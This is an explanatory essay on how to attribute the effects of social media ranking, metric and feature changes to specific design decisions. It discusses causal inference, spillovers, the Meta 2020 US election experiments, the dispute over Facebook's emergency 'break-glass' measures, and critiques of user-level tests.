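# Tracing the effects of platform design changes back to specific decisions

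## How a platform makes a change and what it means to trace an effect to it

Large online platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) use software to choose which posts each user sees and in what order. The companies constantly change the rules that rank posts, the metrics they try to increase, and the buttons and screens that people use. Each of these choices is a *design decision*. Tracing an effect to a design decision means establishing what would have gone differently, for users or for a whole society, if the company had chosen otherwise.

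Tracing an effect to a specific design change is hard even for people inside the companies. In *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Eckles (2021) called it "quite difficult, even with access to proprietary data", partly because the systems are complex and people change their behaviour when the ranking changes.

On 13 July 2026, Hutchinson reported in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* that X had begun to favour posts by mutuals, meaning people who follow each other. A month later Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, credited the change with cutting ragebait (posts that provoke angry replies) by an order of magnitude (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Judging such a claim requires knowing how a feed works and what comparison the claim implies.

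### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

A feed begins with *candidate posts*, the posts the system could show a user at a given moment. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, call this pool the user's inventory. On Facebook, the inventory holds posts from friends, Pages and groups, and a lightweight model first cuts it to about 500 posts, according to Meta's own description, *Facebook Feed AI system*. X draws candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a search across everyone else's posts.

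For each remaining post, the system predicts whether the user would take actions such as liking, commenting on, sharing or hiding it. Machine-learning models make these predictions from records of what people did with earlier posts, and most of the predictions are probabilities. X's model makes about sixty for every post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a 2026 blog post that walks through the company's published code.

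The system then adds the predictions up, each multiplied by a weight. In simplified form, Eckles writes the result as

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + … + w(hide) × P(hide)

where P(like) is the predicted probability that this viewer will like this post and w(like) is the weight on a like. Unwelcome actions such as hiding a post get negative weights. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

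Take two posts and two possible weights on comments, with the weight on likes fixed at 1:

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score, comment weight 1 | Score, comment weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, post A ranks first. With comments weighted 5, post B ranks first, as it does at any comment weight above 2.5. The order changes only because someone edited the comment weight; the posts and the predictions about the reader stay the same.

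These weights are easy to misread because they multiply predicted probabilities. The working values X published on 13 August 2026 included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. Antipov (2026) put the ratio of link copies to likes in the headline, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). But people copy links far less often than they like posts. If a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking a post and a 0.001 chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the link copy adds only 0.02.

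After computing the sum, X applies more rules. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, and it reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, to 62.5 percent for the second and 43.75 percent for the third. The system narrows a few thousand candidates to 35 posts. The effect of a new weight therefore passes through several older rules before it changes what a viewer sees.

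In July, X changed the reply weight. For an original post by a mutual, the August code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, so the predicted chance of a reply counts four times as much as usual. Bier described the change as a "15x boost". Bier may have meant the added 15, or X may have used a different value in July, so the public record leaves some doubt about what X decided.

Platforms also adjust the weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted in an analysis of an earlier code release. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on X's code by a user named Mick, lists five successive values in 2026 for the weight on a viewer marking a post "not interested", from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December. Only the proportions between weights affect the order of a weighted sum, since doubling them all leaves the order unchanged, so this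 change has to be compared with changes in the other weights. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79, even though its own value grew by more than a quarter. It rose relative to the weight on a reply between mutuals, which stayed at 20.

### Metrics, tests and the decision to launch

Staff choose weights to improve a *metric*, the quantity the company measures to judge a change. Eckles's examples are the share of days on which a user logs in, time spent, photos posted, answers to a survey, and advertising revenue. Managers may combine several metrics into one, or try to raise one without making the others much worse. Staff can't rank posts directly by their effect on the metric, because the metric describes a user rather than a post, and because even 100 posts can be ordered in more than 10^156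 ways. They use the score as a stand-in and adjust its weights until the metric moves in the desired direction.

Managers sometimes set the weights by judgement alone, but often they run a *user-level test*, also called an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to the old weights or the new ones. After some days or weeks, staff compare the metric in the two groups. If it is higher in the group with the new weights, and nothing else the company cares about has suffered too much, managers launch the new version to everyone. Normally no group then remains on the old version, so the company loses the simplest way to measure the change's later effects.

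The July change at X was a ranking decision, a change to how the system scores or orders posts. A metric decision changes what the staff count as success, as when Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. It may leave the feed unchanged at first and then shape many later ranking decisions. A feature decision changes what people can see or do on the platform. For example, Facebook added Ticker in 2011, a chronological feed that ran beside the main one.

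These kinds of change overlap in practice. Facebook's "Show more" control is a feature, and Meta lists the chance that a user will click it among its ranking predictions. Likewise, anyone who asks about the effect of a new metric has to decide whether to include the ranking changes staff later made in pursuit of it.

### What an effect is

An effect is a difference between two situations, one of which, the *counterfactual*, did not happen. Let Yᵢ(1) be an outcome for user i under the new version of the platform, such as the number of hostile posts they see in a week, and let Yᵢ(0) be the same outcome under the old version. The effect on that user is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because the same person cannot have both versions at the same time. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

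Comparing before with after doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ragebait on X fell between June and August 2026. Calmer news or another code change might have caused the drop. June is a poor substitute for the counterfactual, which is August without the boost.

Running the formula twice, as in the table above, and comparing the two orders also isn't enough, because re-sorting one day's posts leaves out how people would react to the new order. Eckles gives the example of a relative who posts about politics you dislike, but also about family and fishing. The ranking hides most of the political posts, so it appears to narrow what you see. But in plain time order, you might see so many of them that you unfollow the relative and end up seeing less opposing opinion than you would with the ranking.

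Random assignment solves the problem for groups but not for individuals. Chance decides who gets which version, so the two groups are similar on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The difference between their mean outcomes estimates the *average effect*, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over users. This average can hide opposite effects, since a change that helps half the users and hurts the other half equally has an average effect of zero.

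Researchers often report average effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much an outcome typically varies across people. Suppose users with the old ranking spend 30 minutes a day on the app, users with the new one spend 30.5, and the SD is 20 minutes. The effect is half a minute, or 0.025 SD. Using SDs lets readers compare an effect on minutes with an effect on, say, answers to a questionnaire about political hostility. A different random draw of users would have given a slightly different estimate, so analysts add a *confidence interval*, perhaps 0.3 to 0.7 minutes. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95 percent of the 95 percent intervals would contain the true effect. The interval narrows as the number of users grows.

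The interval accounts only for chance in the random assignment. The notation Yᵢ(1) also assumes that a user's outcome depends only on that user's own version, which is usually false on a social platform. If the new ranking shows your post to more of your friends, you may get more comments, whichever version you have yourself. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that a person moved to a time-ordered feed still sees content that friends found through the algorithm and shared. An effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome is called a *spillover*.

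With spillovers, the outcome for user i depends on everybody's version, so the notation becomes Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ), where each z is 1 for a user with the change and 0 for a user without it. The *total effect* is the average over all users of

Yᵢ(1, 1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0, …, 0)

which compares a world where everyone has the change with a world where nobody has it.

A user-level test can badly misestimate the effect of launching a change to everyone. Suppose a boost leads people who have it to write 0.2 more replies a day. Suppose also that everyone, with or without the boost, writes more replies in proportion to the share of their friends who have it, up to 0.3 more a day when all of them do. If staff test the boost on half the users, people in both groups will have it among about half their friends. Both groups then write 0.15 more replies because of their friends, so the difference between them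 is still 0.2. Launching the boost to everyone would raise replies by 0.5. If the influence of friends were −0.2 instead, the test would still measure 0.2, but the launch would have no overall effect. Adding users to the test would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

Bier's figure could have come from a user-level test, a comparison of one month with another, or a rough impression. Bier didn't say which, and each would measure something different.

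### What a change does, and what caused a harm

The question so far has been what follows from a change. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) call this the *effects of causes* and distinguish it from the *causes of effects*, where someone has already suffered a harm and wants to know whether a particular earlier event produced it. A company deciding whether to launch a change needs to answer the first kind of question, while a court or a parent usually has the second.

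Dawid and Musio's example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to establish the general claim that the drug can cause diabetes and the specific claim that it had caused theirs. The court would consider the general claim only for the highest dose. In the two cases selected for close attention, it held that the women could not establish the specific claim, and the manufacturer won.

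Better trials would not necessarily have settled those two cases. Suppose a platform runs a perfect test, with unlimited users and no spillovers, and finds that 3 percent of users on a new ranking suffer harassment in a given month, against 2 percent on the old one. The average effect is an increase of one percentage point, but the test does not show whether the new ranking caused the harassment of any particular user.

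The new ranking may protect nobody from harassment. In that case, of every 100 users, two would have been harassed anyway and one more is harassed because of the change, so the chance that the change caused this user's harassment is one in three. Or the new ranking may redirect harassment, sparing the two users who would have been harassed under the old ranking and exposing three others. Then the change caused all three cases, and the chance is 1. Both possibilities produce the same harassment rates, 3 percent under the new ranking and 2 percent under the old one. A larger test could not distinguish them, because that would require observing the same people under both rankings.

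Dawid and Musio give the general result. Let Y be 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if not. For a person who had the change and suffered the harm, the probability of causation is

PC = P(Y(0) = 0 | Y(1) = 1)

the chance that someone whom the harm strikes with the change would have escaped it without. This assumes that the person resembles the people in the data, and that having the change was unrelated to how the person would respond to it. Let RR be the risk ratio, the risk with the change divided by the risk without it. The data then guarantee only that PC is at least 1 − 1/RR. In the harassment example RR is 1.5, which gives the one-third. There is an upper limit too, but for rare harms it is usually 1 and so rules nothing out. A risk ratio above 2 puts PC above one half, which may satisfy a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities. A ratio below 2 does not show that PC is below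 one half, though it is tempting to read it that way.

Extra information about the person, or about a step between the cause and the harm, can narrow the range. On a platform, one such step would be the harasser finding the victim through a post that the new weights had pushed up. Somebody could check whether that happened only if the company had kept a record of it.

The backward question also needs a definite alternative, because "the algorithm caused it" has no definite meaning without one. If a patient fell ill after taking 80 milligrams of a drug, we might ask whether she fell ill because she took 80 milligrams instead of 40, or because she took the drug at all. Similarly, X's reply weight of 20 could be compared with 5, with zero, or with a feed in time order. Eckles mentions TikTok and YouTube as platforms that have no obvious default for comparison.

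Research on politics has the same gap. Earlier large experiments, including a collaboration with Meta, found little evidence that switching people from an algorithmic feed to a time-ordered one changed their political attitudes. These experiments measured the effect of switching the algorithm off. As Nature Asia noted in summarising a later experiment on X, they could not determine whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the studies began, which many readers wanted to know.

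When the harm is to a society, even the bounds on PC cannot be calculated, because they apply to one person drawn from a population of similar people and to one suspected cause. A country where political hostility has risen for ten years has only one history, and several platforms each made many changes during that time. Dawid and Musio consider the theory of several competing causes too immature for detailed statistical treatment.

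### Five views on how to proceed

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what to do with them. Some think randomised tests on users are still the best guide available, despite what they miss, and Eckles warned the senators against policies that would discourage them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that tests on individuals cannot reliably show effects on a society, because effects on a society are not the sum of effects on its individual members. Piccardi and colleagues want outside researchers to run the experiments, by re-ordering feeds in volunteers' browsers without the platform's cooperation. Others want the law to require platforms to run long experiments and publish the results. Some think companies can be held responsible for the harm their products do before anyone has isolated the part each decision played.

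## The view that randomised tests on users are the best guide

The case for user-level tests begins with a weakness of surveys. People with extreme political views are more likely to read posts they agree with, so a survey that finds extreme views among readers of such posts cannot show that the posts produced the views. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about earlier research on echo chambers. The politics a reader already had is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

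Random assignment balances the confounders that analysts have measured and can adjust for, as well as those nobody measured. Supporters of tests point out that platforms are unusually good places to run them. A company can change one ranking rule for half the participants while both halves live through the same election and the same week's news. It can also draw participants from a very large pool of users. In late 2020, 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month.

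### A test from start to finish

Nyhan and colleagues describe nearly every step of their experiment, so it makes a good example. They wanted to know whether people would become less polarised if Facebook showed them fewer posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning.

Before any data were available, the researchers registered the outcomes and analysis they planned. This *preregistration* stops a team from measuring dozens of attitudes and reporting only those that changed. They then recruited adult users with invitations at the top of the feed, and asked about their politics in two surveys in August and September 2020. A company running a routine test can skip this stage because it gets clicks and time spent from its own logs, but those logs don't record attitudes.

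Software then assigned each participant to the treatment or control group with equal probability. It did this within blocks of similar people so that chance would not put most of the heavy users, for example, in one group. Participants did not know which group they were in. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook pushed posts from like-minded sources down the treatment group's feeds, whatever the posts were about, while the control group kept the normal feed. The team chose the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

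The change did affect what people saw. On a typical day, a participant in the control group viewed 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while a participant in the treatment group viewed 255, 92 of them from such sources. Without a difference like this, a finding of no effect on attitudes would mean little.

The researchers also had to check who had dropped out. If a new feed leads one kind of person to quit, the remaining groups no longer match, and the benefit of random assignment is lost. Of 28,296 eligible participants, 23,377 completed at least one survey after the election, and those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

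The team then compared the two groups' average answers. They used the earlier surveys to remove predictable variation, and weighted the answers so that the sample resembled Facebook's users. They also had to allow for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a test of a change that has no effect gives a false alarm one time in twenty. With eight independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. The researchers therefore adjusted their results to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the effects they report.

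A randomised test isolates a design decision together with everything that follows from it in the feed. Demoting like-minded sources, for example, also cut uncivil posts from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of views, and posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation from 0.76 to 0.55 percent. If attitudes had changed, the test could not have shown which of these shifts changed them. When the aim is to trace an effect to a design decision, the combined change is usually the right thing to isolate.

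### How many people a test needs

Suppose each group has n people and the outcome is in SDs. The difference between the two averages then has a typical chance error, called the *standard error*, of √(2/n). By convention, researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent threshold. For that, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 to clear it 80 percent of the time. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

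n ≈ 16 / d² people per group

Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD requires about 1,600 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.01 SD requires about 160,000, because an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people to detect. Detecting the half-minute increase in daily use from the earlier example, 0.025 SD, would require 25,600.

Facebook has enough users to detect very small effects on outcomes recorded in its logs. If it put 1 percent of its US monthly users in each group, it would have 2.3 million people per group and could detect an effect of about 0.0026 standard deviations. If daily use has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, that is roughly three seconds a day.

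Attitudes are much harder to study, because people have to agree to take part and then answer questions. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people to leave the platforms for several weeks. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users. About 673,000 clicked the invitation, 52,821 consented and were willing to deactivate their accounts, and 19,857 were included in the main analysis, about one in 530 of those invited. A platform's size therefore helps much less with political questions than with commercial ones.

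Good baseline surveys recover some of the lost precision. With about 11,700 people per group, the formula gives Nyhan and colleagues a smallest detectable effect of 0.037 SD. They report 0.019 SD for *affective polarisation*, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Their use of the baseline answers can explain the difference, because the smallest detectable effect halves if those answers predict three quarters of the variation in the later ones.

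Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. The experiment could detect an effect of 0.019 SD, which is about as large as one year of that trend. The comparison is loose because the surveys differ, but it helps readers judge the size of the numbers that follow.

### What the 2020 election experiments found

Both experiments were part of a project on the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 more academics to work with Meta's researchers. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a page from CSMaP, the centre Tucker co-directs, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings. Meta paid for the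 research but did not pay the academics.

Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for about three months. One was the test of like-minded sources. Another gave consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a *chronological feed*, with the newest posts first. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) collects the main results of that test. The third, reported in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), removed every reshared post from the feeds of a random set of consenting Facebook users. Recruiters advertised this third study to 14.6 million people, and 1.3 percent consented to take part.

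All three changed what people saw. The table shows the share of Facebook feed content from sources with the user's own leaning and from *cross-cutting* sources, which have the opposite leaning.

| Feed | Like-minded sources | Cross-cutting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Normal feed (control) | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |

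Switching to a chronological feed and removing reshares each reduced material from both like-minded and opposing sources, because politically mixed sources took up more of the feed. Even demoting like-minded sources replaced them with more mixed material than opposing material.

The chronological feed, which some critics of ranking had proposed as a remedy for polarisation, had other effects that they might not have expected. In the experiment, uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Political content also rose, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023). Participants spent much less time on the platforms. These results are a good argument for testing, because someone who reasoned only from a dislike of algorithms would probably have predicted less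 untrustworthy content.

Neither the chronological feed nor the removal of reshares significantly changed affective polarisation or people's positions on issues. Removing reshares did reduce participants' knowledge of the news, though Guess and colleagues were unsure whether this would hold for all Facebook users. In the like-minded experiment, seven of the eight main estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight outcomes. This bound is looser than it sounds, because 0.12 SD of affective polarisation equals almost six years of change at the national rate, but their estimate for affective polarisation is much more precise than the bound.

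The deactivation experiment went further by removing the whole product. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, who had all used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Because everyone left at first, both groups had a similar experience of the study, and comparing them measures the effect of five more weeks away. Some people in the six-week group logged back in, so the researchers scaled the results to estimate the effect of staying away completely.

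Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 SD, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090 SD, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Leaving Facebook also reduced knowledge of recent news by 0.098 SD. It may have made people slightly better at recognising false stories, but the effect was not significant after adjusting for multiple outcomes. Turnout didn't change measurably.

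Two of the results would just pass the usual significance threshold if taken alone, but neither passed after that adjustment. Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 SD, with an interval from −0.062 to almost exactly zero. It also shifted reported votes away from Donald Trump, by an amount equal to 1.3 percent of his voters switching to Joe Biden. Allcott and colleagues therefore report no significant effect on either outcome, which is correct but weaker than a finding of no effect. If the polarisation estimate is real, five weeks away from Facebook had an effect equal in size to about a year and a half of the national trend. Allcott and colleagues also correctly describe the estimate as small relative to the long-term trend, which has run for more than forty years.

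Results can also differ from one election to another. An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterms, found that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on issues by 0.10 SD. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues could rule out a reduction of 0.04 SD or more. They suggest that the presidential election may have exposed everyone to so much politics that Facebook made less difference, or that the surveys asked about different issues.

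Effects on mood have been more consistent. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025), a later paper from the 2020 project, found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of deactivation during the 2022 French presidential election, pooled its result with earlier ones and found an average gain in wellbeing of 0.05 SD. Randomised tests can evidently detect small effects on how people feel, and they give similar results in different countries. This makes it harder to dismiss the political results on the grounds that the method is too insensitive to detect anything.

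### What the researchers claimed, and what Meta claimed

Andrew Guess, lead author on the chronological-feed and reshares papers, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023) that ranking and viral features "substantially shape people's experience". But he saw limited evidence that they had affected political attitudes or behaviour off the platform.

The papers qualify this in several ways. Three months may be too short to show an effect, and results from the United States may not hold elsewhere. The influence of friends who still had ranked feeds may have diluted the effect of the chronological feed. Nyhan and colleagues add that their design cannot capture the effects of years of earlier Facebook use. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they say that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises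 them. Allcott and colleagues note that if many people left Facebook at once, news outlets might change what they cover, which no test on scattered individuals would detect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues base a much broader objection on interactions of this kind.

Meta's summary was bolder. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the first papers added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". The word "alone" makes this claim hard to refute, but switching a feature off does not show what it had already done to people. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* accused the company of distorting the results to serve its own interests, and criticised news headlines that had echoed the distortion.

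In *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, Munger called the chronological feed as good an intervention as anyone could hope for and was confident in the researchers' technical work. But Munger was frustrated by headlines suggesting that Facebook hadn't ruined politics, since everyone involved agreed the experiments could not have shown that.

Even a flawless test may cover only the alternatives that a company is willing to build. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he says that Meta didn't let researchers propose changes that would have required new engineering.

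### The emergency measures of 2020

A test compares the new version with whatever the control group has, and the control group's feed changed during this project. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, emergency changes to the feed intended to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a 2024 letter to *Science* by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, pointed out that the chronological-feed paper had not reported these measures.

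Their evidence comes from outside the experiment, from a Meta dataset of links shared on Facebook. They counted views of news from more than a thousand outlets and sorted the outlets by an independent rating of their factual accuracy. Untrustworthy outlets' share of these views fell by about 24 percent and stayed lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, a period that covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

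The chronological-feed paper reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of this gap. Measures that lower a post's rank have little effect in a feed sorted by time, so they would mostly have improved the algorithmic feed, which the control group used.

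Suppose the measures cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24 percent and did not affect the chronological feed. By a rough calculation, the ordinary algorithm would then have shown about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed if the measures applied throughout the experiment, and about 32 percent less if they applied only for the 51 days. Both differences are smaller than the one the paper reported.

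These figures could be quite inaccurate. The experimenters classified posts by whether their source had two or more misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues classified news outlets. The 24 percent also comes from a before-and-after comparison, a kind of evidence that supporters of randomised tests distrust. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation might have increased the drop they estimated. David Lazer, one of the project's academic researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the measures "had pretty dramatic effects", though nobody could say which of them had mattered.

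The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed only with the ranking Facebook was running during the study, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They maintained that their overall conclusions stood and noted that the paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. The paper did include that warning, but it was about algorithms that might differ elsewhere and did not mention that Facebook's had changed partway through the study.

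Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Both accounts could be true. *Science* printed an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), alongside the letter. The editorial said that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

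In 2025 the dispute widened to cover the whole partnership. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, denied that the academics had let Meta control the coding of variables in the studies. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* countered that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

The dispute affects some of the four experiments more than others. In the reshares and like-minded experiments, both groups kept Facebook's ranking except for the change being tested, so the emergency measures affected both and should largely cancel out of the comparison. Even so, the results come from an unusually restrained version of Facebook. The deactivation experiment mostly avoids the problem because participants got their accounts back on 4 November.

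The chronological-feed experiment is the one in doubt. Its least certain conclusion is that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from untrustworthy content as strongly as the paper reported. The finding on polarisation is also uncertain, because if the measures made the control group's feed calmer, they could have hidden a polarising effect of the usual algorithm.

Comparing the gap in exposure between the two randomised groups before and after 3 November would provide a direct check. If the gap was much smaller in October than afterwards, Bagchi and colleagues are right about the measures' importance. Attitudes are harder to check this way if the researchers measured all outcomes after the election, as they did in the like-minded experiment.

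## The view that tests on individuals cannot show effects on a society

A comparison between individuals can miss an effect on everyone. Suppose a researcher gives air conditioners to a random half of a city's households, and the extra demand overloads the power grid and blacks out the whole city. Both halves lose power for the same number of hours, so comparing them shows no effect of air conditioners on blackouts. The randomisation worked, and a larger experiment would give the same wrong answer.

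Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that people make a similar mistake when they use tests on individual users to judge what social media does to a society. They regard platforms as *complex systems*, whose parts interact so strongly that nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole by adding up the parts. Polarisation and the spread of misinformation arise from interactions between people, so a test on scattered individuals may measure something quite different from the effect on a country.

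### Why the two effects can differ

The effect on a society can be much larger than the direct effects on individuals. During the 2010 US elections, Facebook let some users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done the same. Researchers estimated that this produced 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it, and another 280,000 through their friends. A study that counted only the direct effect would have found less than a fifth of the total. But this was also a randomised experiment, and the researchers could estimate the indirect effect because they tracked the friends too.

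Experiments that remove a feature can also miss the lasting effects of past use. If a random group of long-time users of Duolingo, the language-learning app, were asked to stop for a week, they would lose almost none of their fluency, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this *hysteresis*, a form of *path dependence* in which a state persists after its cause is gone. Years of Facebook's recommendations may have shaped whom a person follows, and demoting like-minded posts for three months doesn't change that list. They also cite a recent experiment on X in which switching the algorithm on had an effect but switching it off had no detectable effect.

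Feedback makes a test's result depend on its timing. Long-term smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look like a safe way to stay calm and slim. On YouTube, a viewer's choices influence the recommendations, which then influence what the viewer wants to watch, so measuring the recommendations and the viewer's preferences at one moment cannot show how either developed.

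Spillovers also limit these tests. In the 2020 test of like-minded sources, the posts that could appear in participants' feeds came largely from people who still had Facebook's normal feed. The experiment could demote some of those posts, but it couldn't change what the normal feed had already led friends to see and share.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these problems mostly to push estimates towards zero, though they accept that some tests will overestimate. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on other people's reactions reinforcing the direct effect, and sometimes they won't. Felton (2026) points out in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that heavy social media use across a society might also create pressure on companies to remove harmful content, or demand for apps that limit screen time.

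### A good answer to a different question

Felton makes a related argument about teenagers' mental health, and states more exactly what the usual experiments measure. Write a person's own treatment first and everyone else's after it. An experiment that pays one teenager in a school to quit social media estimates the average of

Yᵢ(1, 0, …, 0) − Yᵢ(0, 0, …, 0)

where 1 means quitting. The total effect is the difference it would make if everybody quit. Felton compares this to a cramped apartment building full of smokers. If one resident quits, that person still breathes everyone else's smoke, so the benefit is smaller than if the whole building had quit.

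A teenager who quits a platform alone may still see posts on her friends' phones and become anxious because they are. She may also lose touch with them, because they now arrange their social lives online. If news outlets publish more alarming stories because such stories spread well, she will still read them.

The usual experiments also make the wrong comparison. To learn what social media has done to a 16-year-old who joined at 14, we would want to compare two years of use with no use. Most experiments instead compare two years and three weeks of use with two years of use followed by three weeks off.

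Felton notes that an experiment on 80 strangers from different towns may involve no spillovers between participants, in which case it correctly estimates the effect of quitting alone. Critics of user-level tests sometimes miss this. The estimate is useful to someone deciding whether to quit, or to a parent whose child's friends are all online. Bak-Coleman and colleagues agree that it is useful for such decisions, but elsewhere they describe the Meta experiments as biased towards zero. "Biased" is the right word if someone reads the estimate as the total effect, which it understates, but the estimate may be exactly right for a person acting alone.

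### What a null result can still count against

In the 2020 experiments, changes to the feed left polarisation roughly where it was. This argument mainly weakens the inference that Facebook had therefore not polarised the country. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower finding that demoting like-minded posts for three months, for a small share of users, did not make those users measurably less polarised. The experiments also still show how the changes affected what participants saw, though a launch to everyone would also change what their friends shared.

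A null result is less reassuring the more often the test would miss a real harm. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a platform has polarised a society, and that a test finds nothing 95 percent of the time if the platform is harmless. If the test would also find nothing 80 percent of the time when the platform is harmful, a null result lowers your probability of harm only to 46 percent. If it would miss the harm just 20 percent of the time, the probability falls to 17 percent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give good reasons to think the miss rate is high, but they don't estimate it, and the practical force of their argument depends on how high it is.

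I think this is where the experimenters have their best reply.

A society changes only if people in it change, and tests on individuals can put an upper limit on the direct part of that change. The like-minded experiment could detect an effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD. If polarisation spread between friends as strongly as voting did in 2010, the total effect would be 5.7 times the direct one, so a total effect of about 0.11 SD could have gone undetected. That is a nontrivial amount, equal to about five years of the national trend. But for a total effect of 0.5 SD to go undetected, it would have to be 26 times the direct effect, and critics who believe in harms that large should explain what would multiply the effect that much.

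If a ranking change leads politicians or news outlets to behave differently, everyone encounters the result whichever feed they have, as in the blackout. The reply does not account for this, because multiplying the direct effect cannot capture it. It also leaves out any effects Facebook had already had on people before 2020.

Some critics would instead shift the burden of proof. Munger finds it absurd to assume that platforms had no effect until somebody proves otherwise. That is a fair objection, but rejecting the assumption doesn't establish whether the effect was good or bad, or how large it was. If small effects in user-level tests are compatible with great harm, the critics need to name some other result that would change their minds.

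Felton names a prediction that could test this view. If scale matters, studies of whole groups should find larger effects per person than similar studies of individuals. One recent trial that randomised groups offers suggestive evidence of this, although only about a third of the other group members deactivated when asked. It would count against the view if the prediction repeatedly failed, or if launches across whole communities left the supposed harm unchanged.

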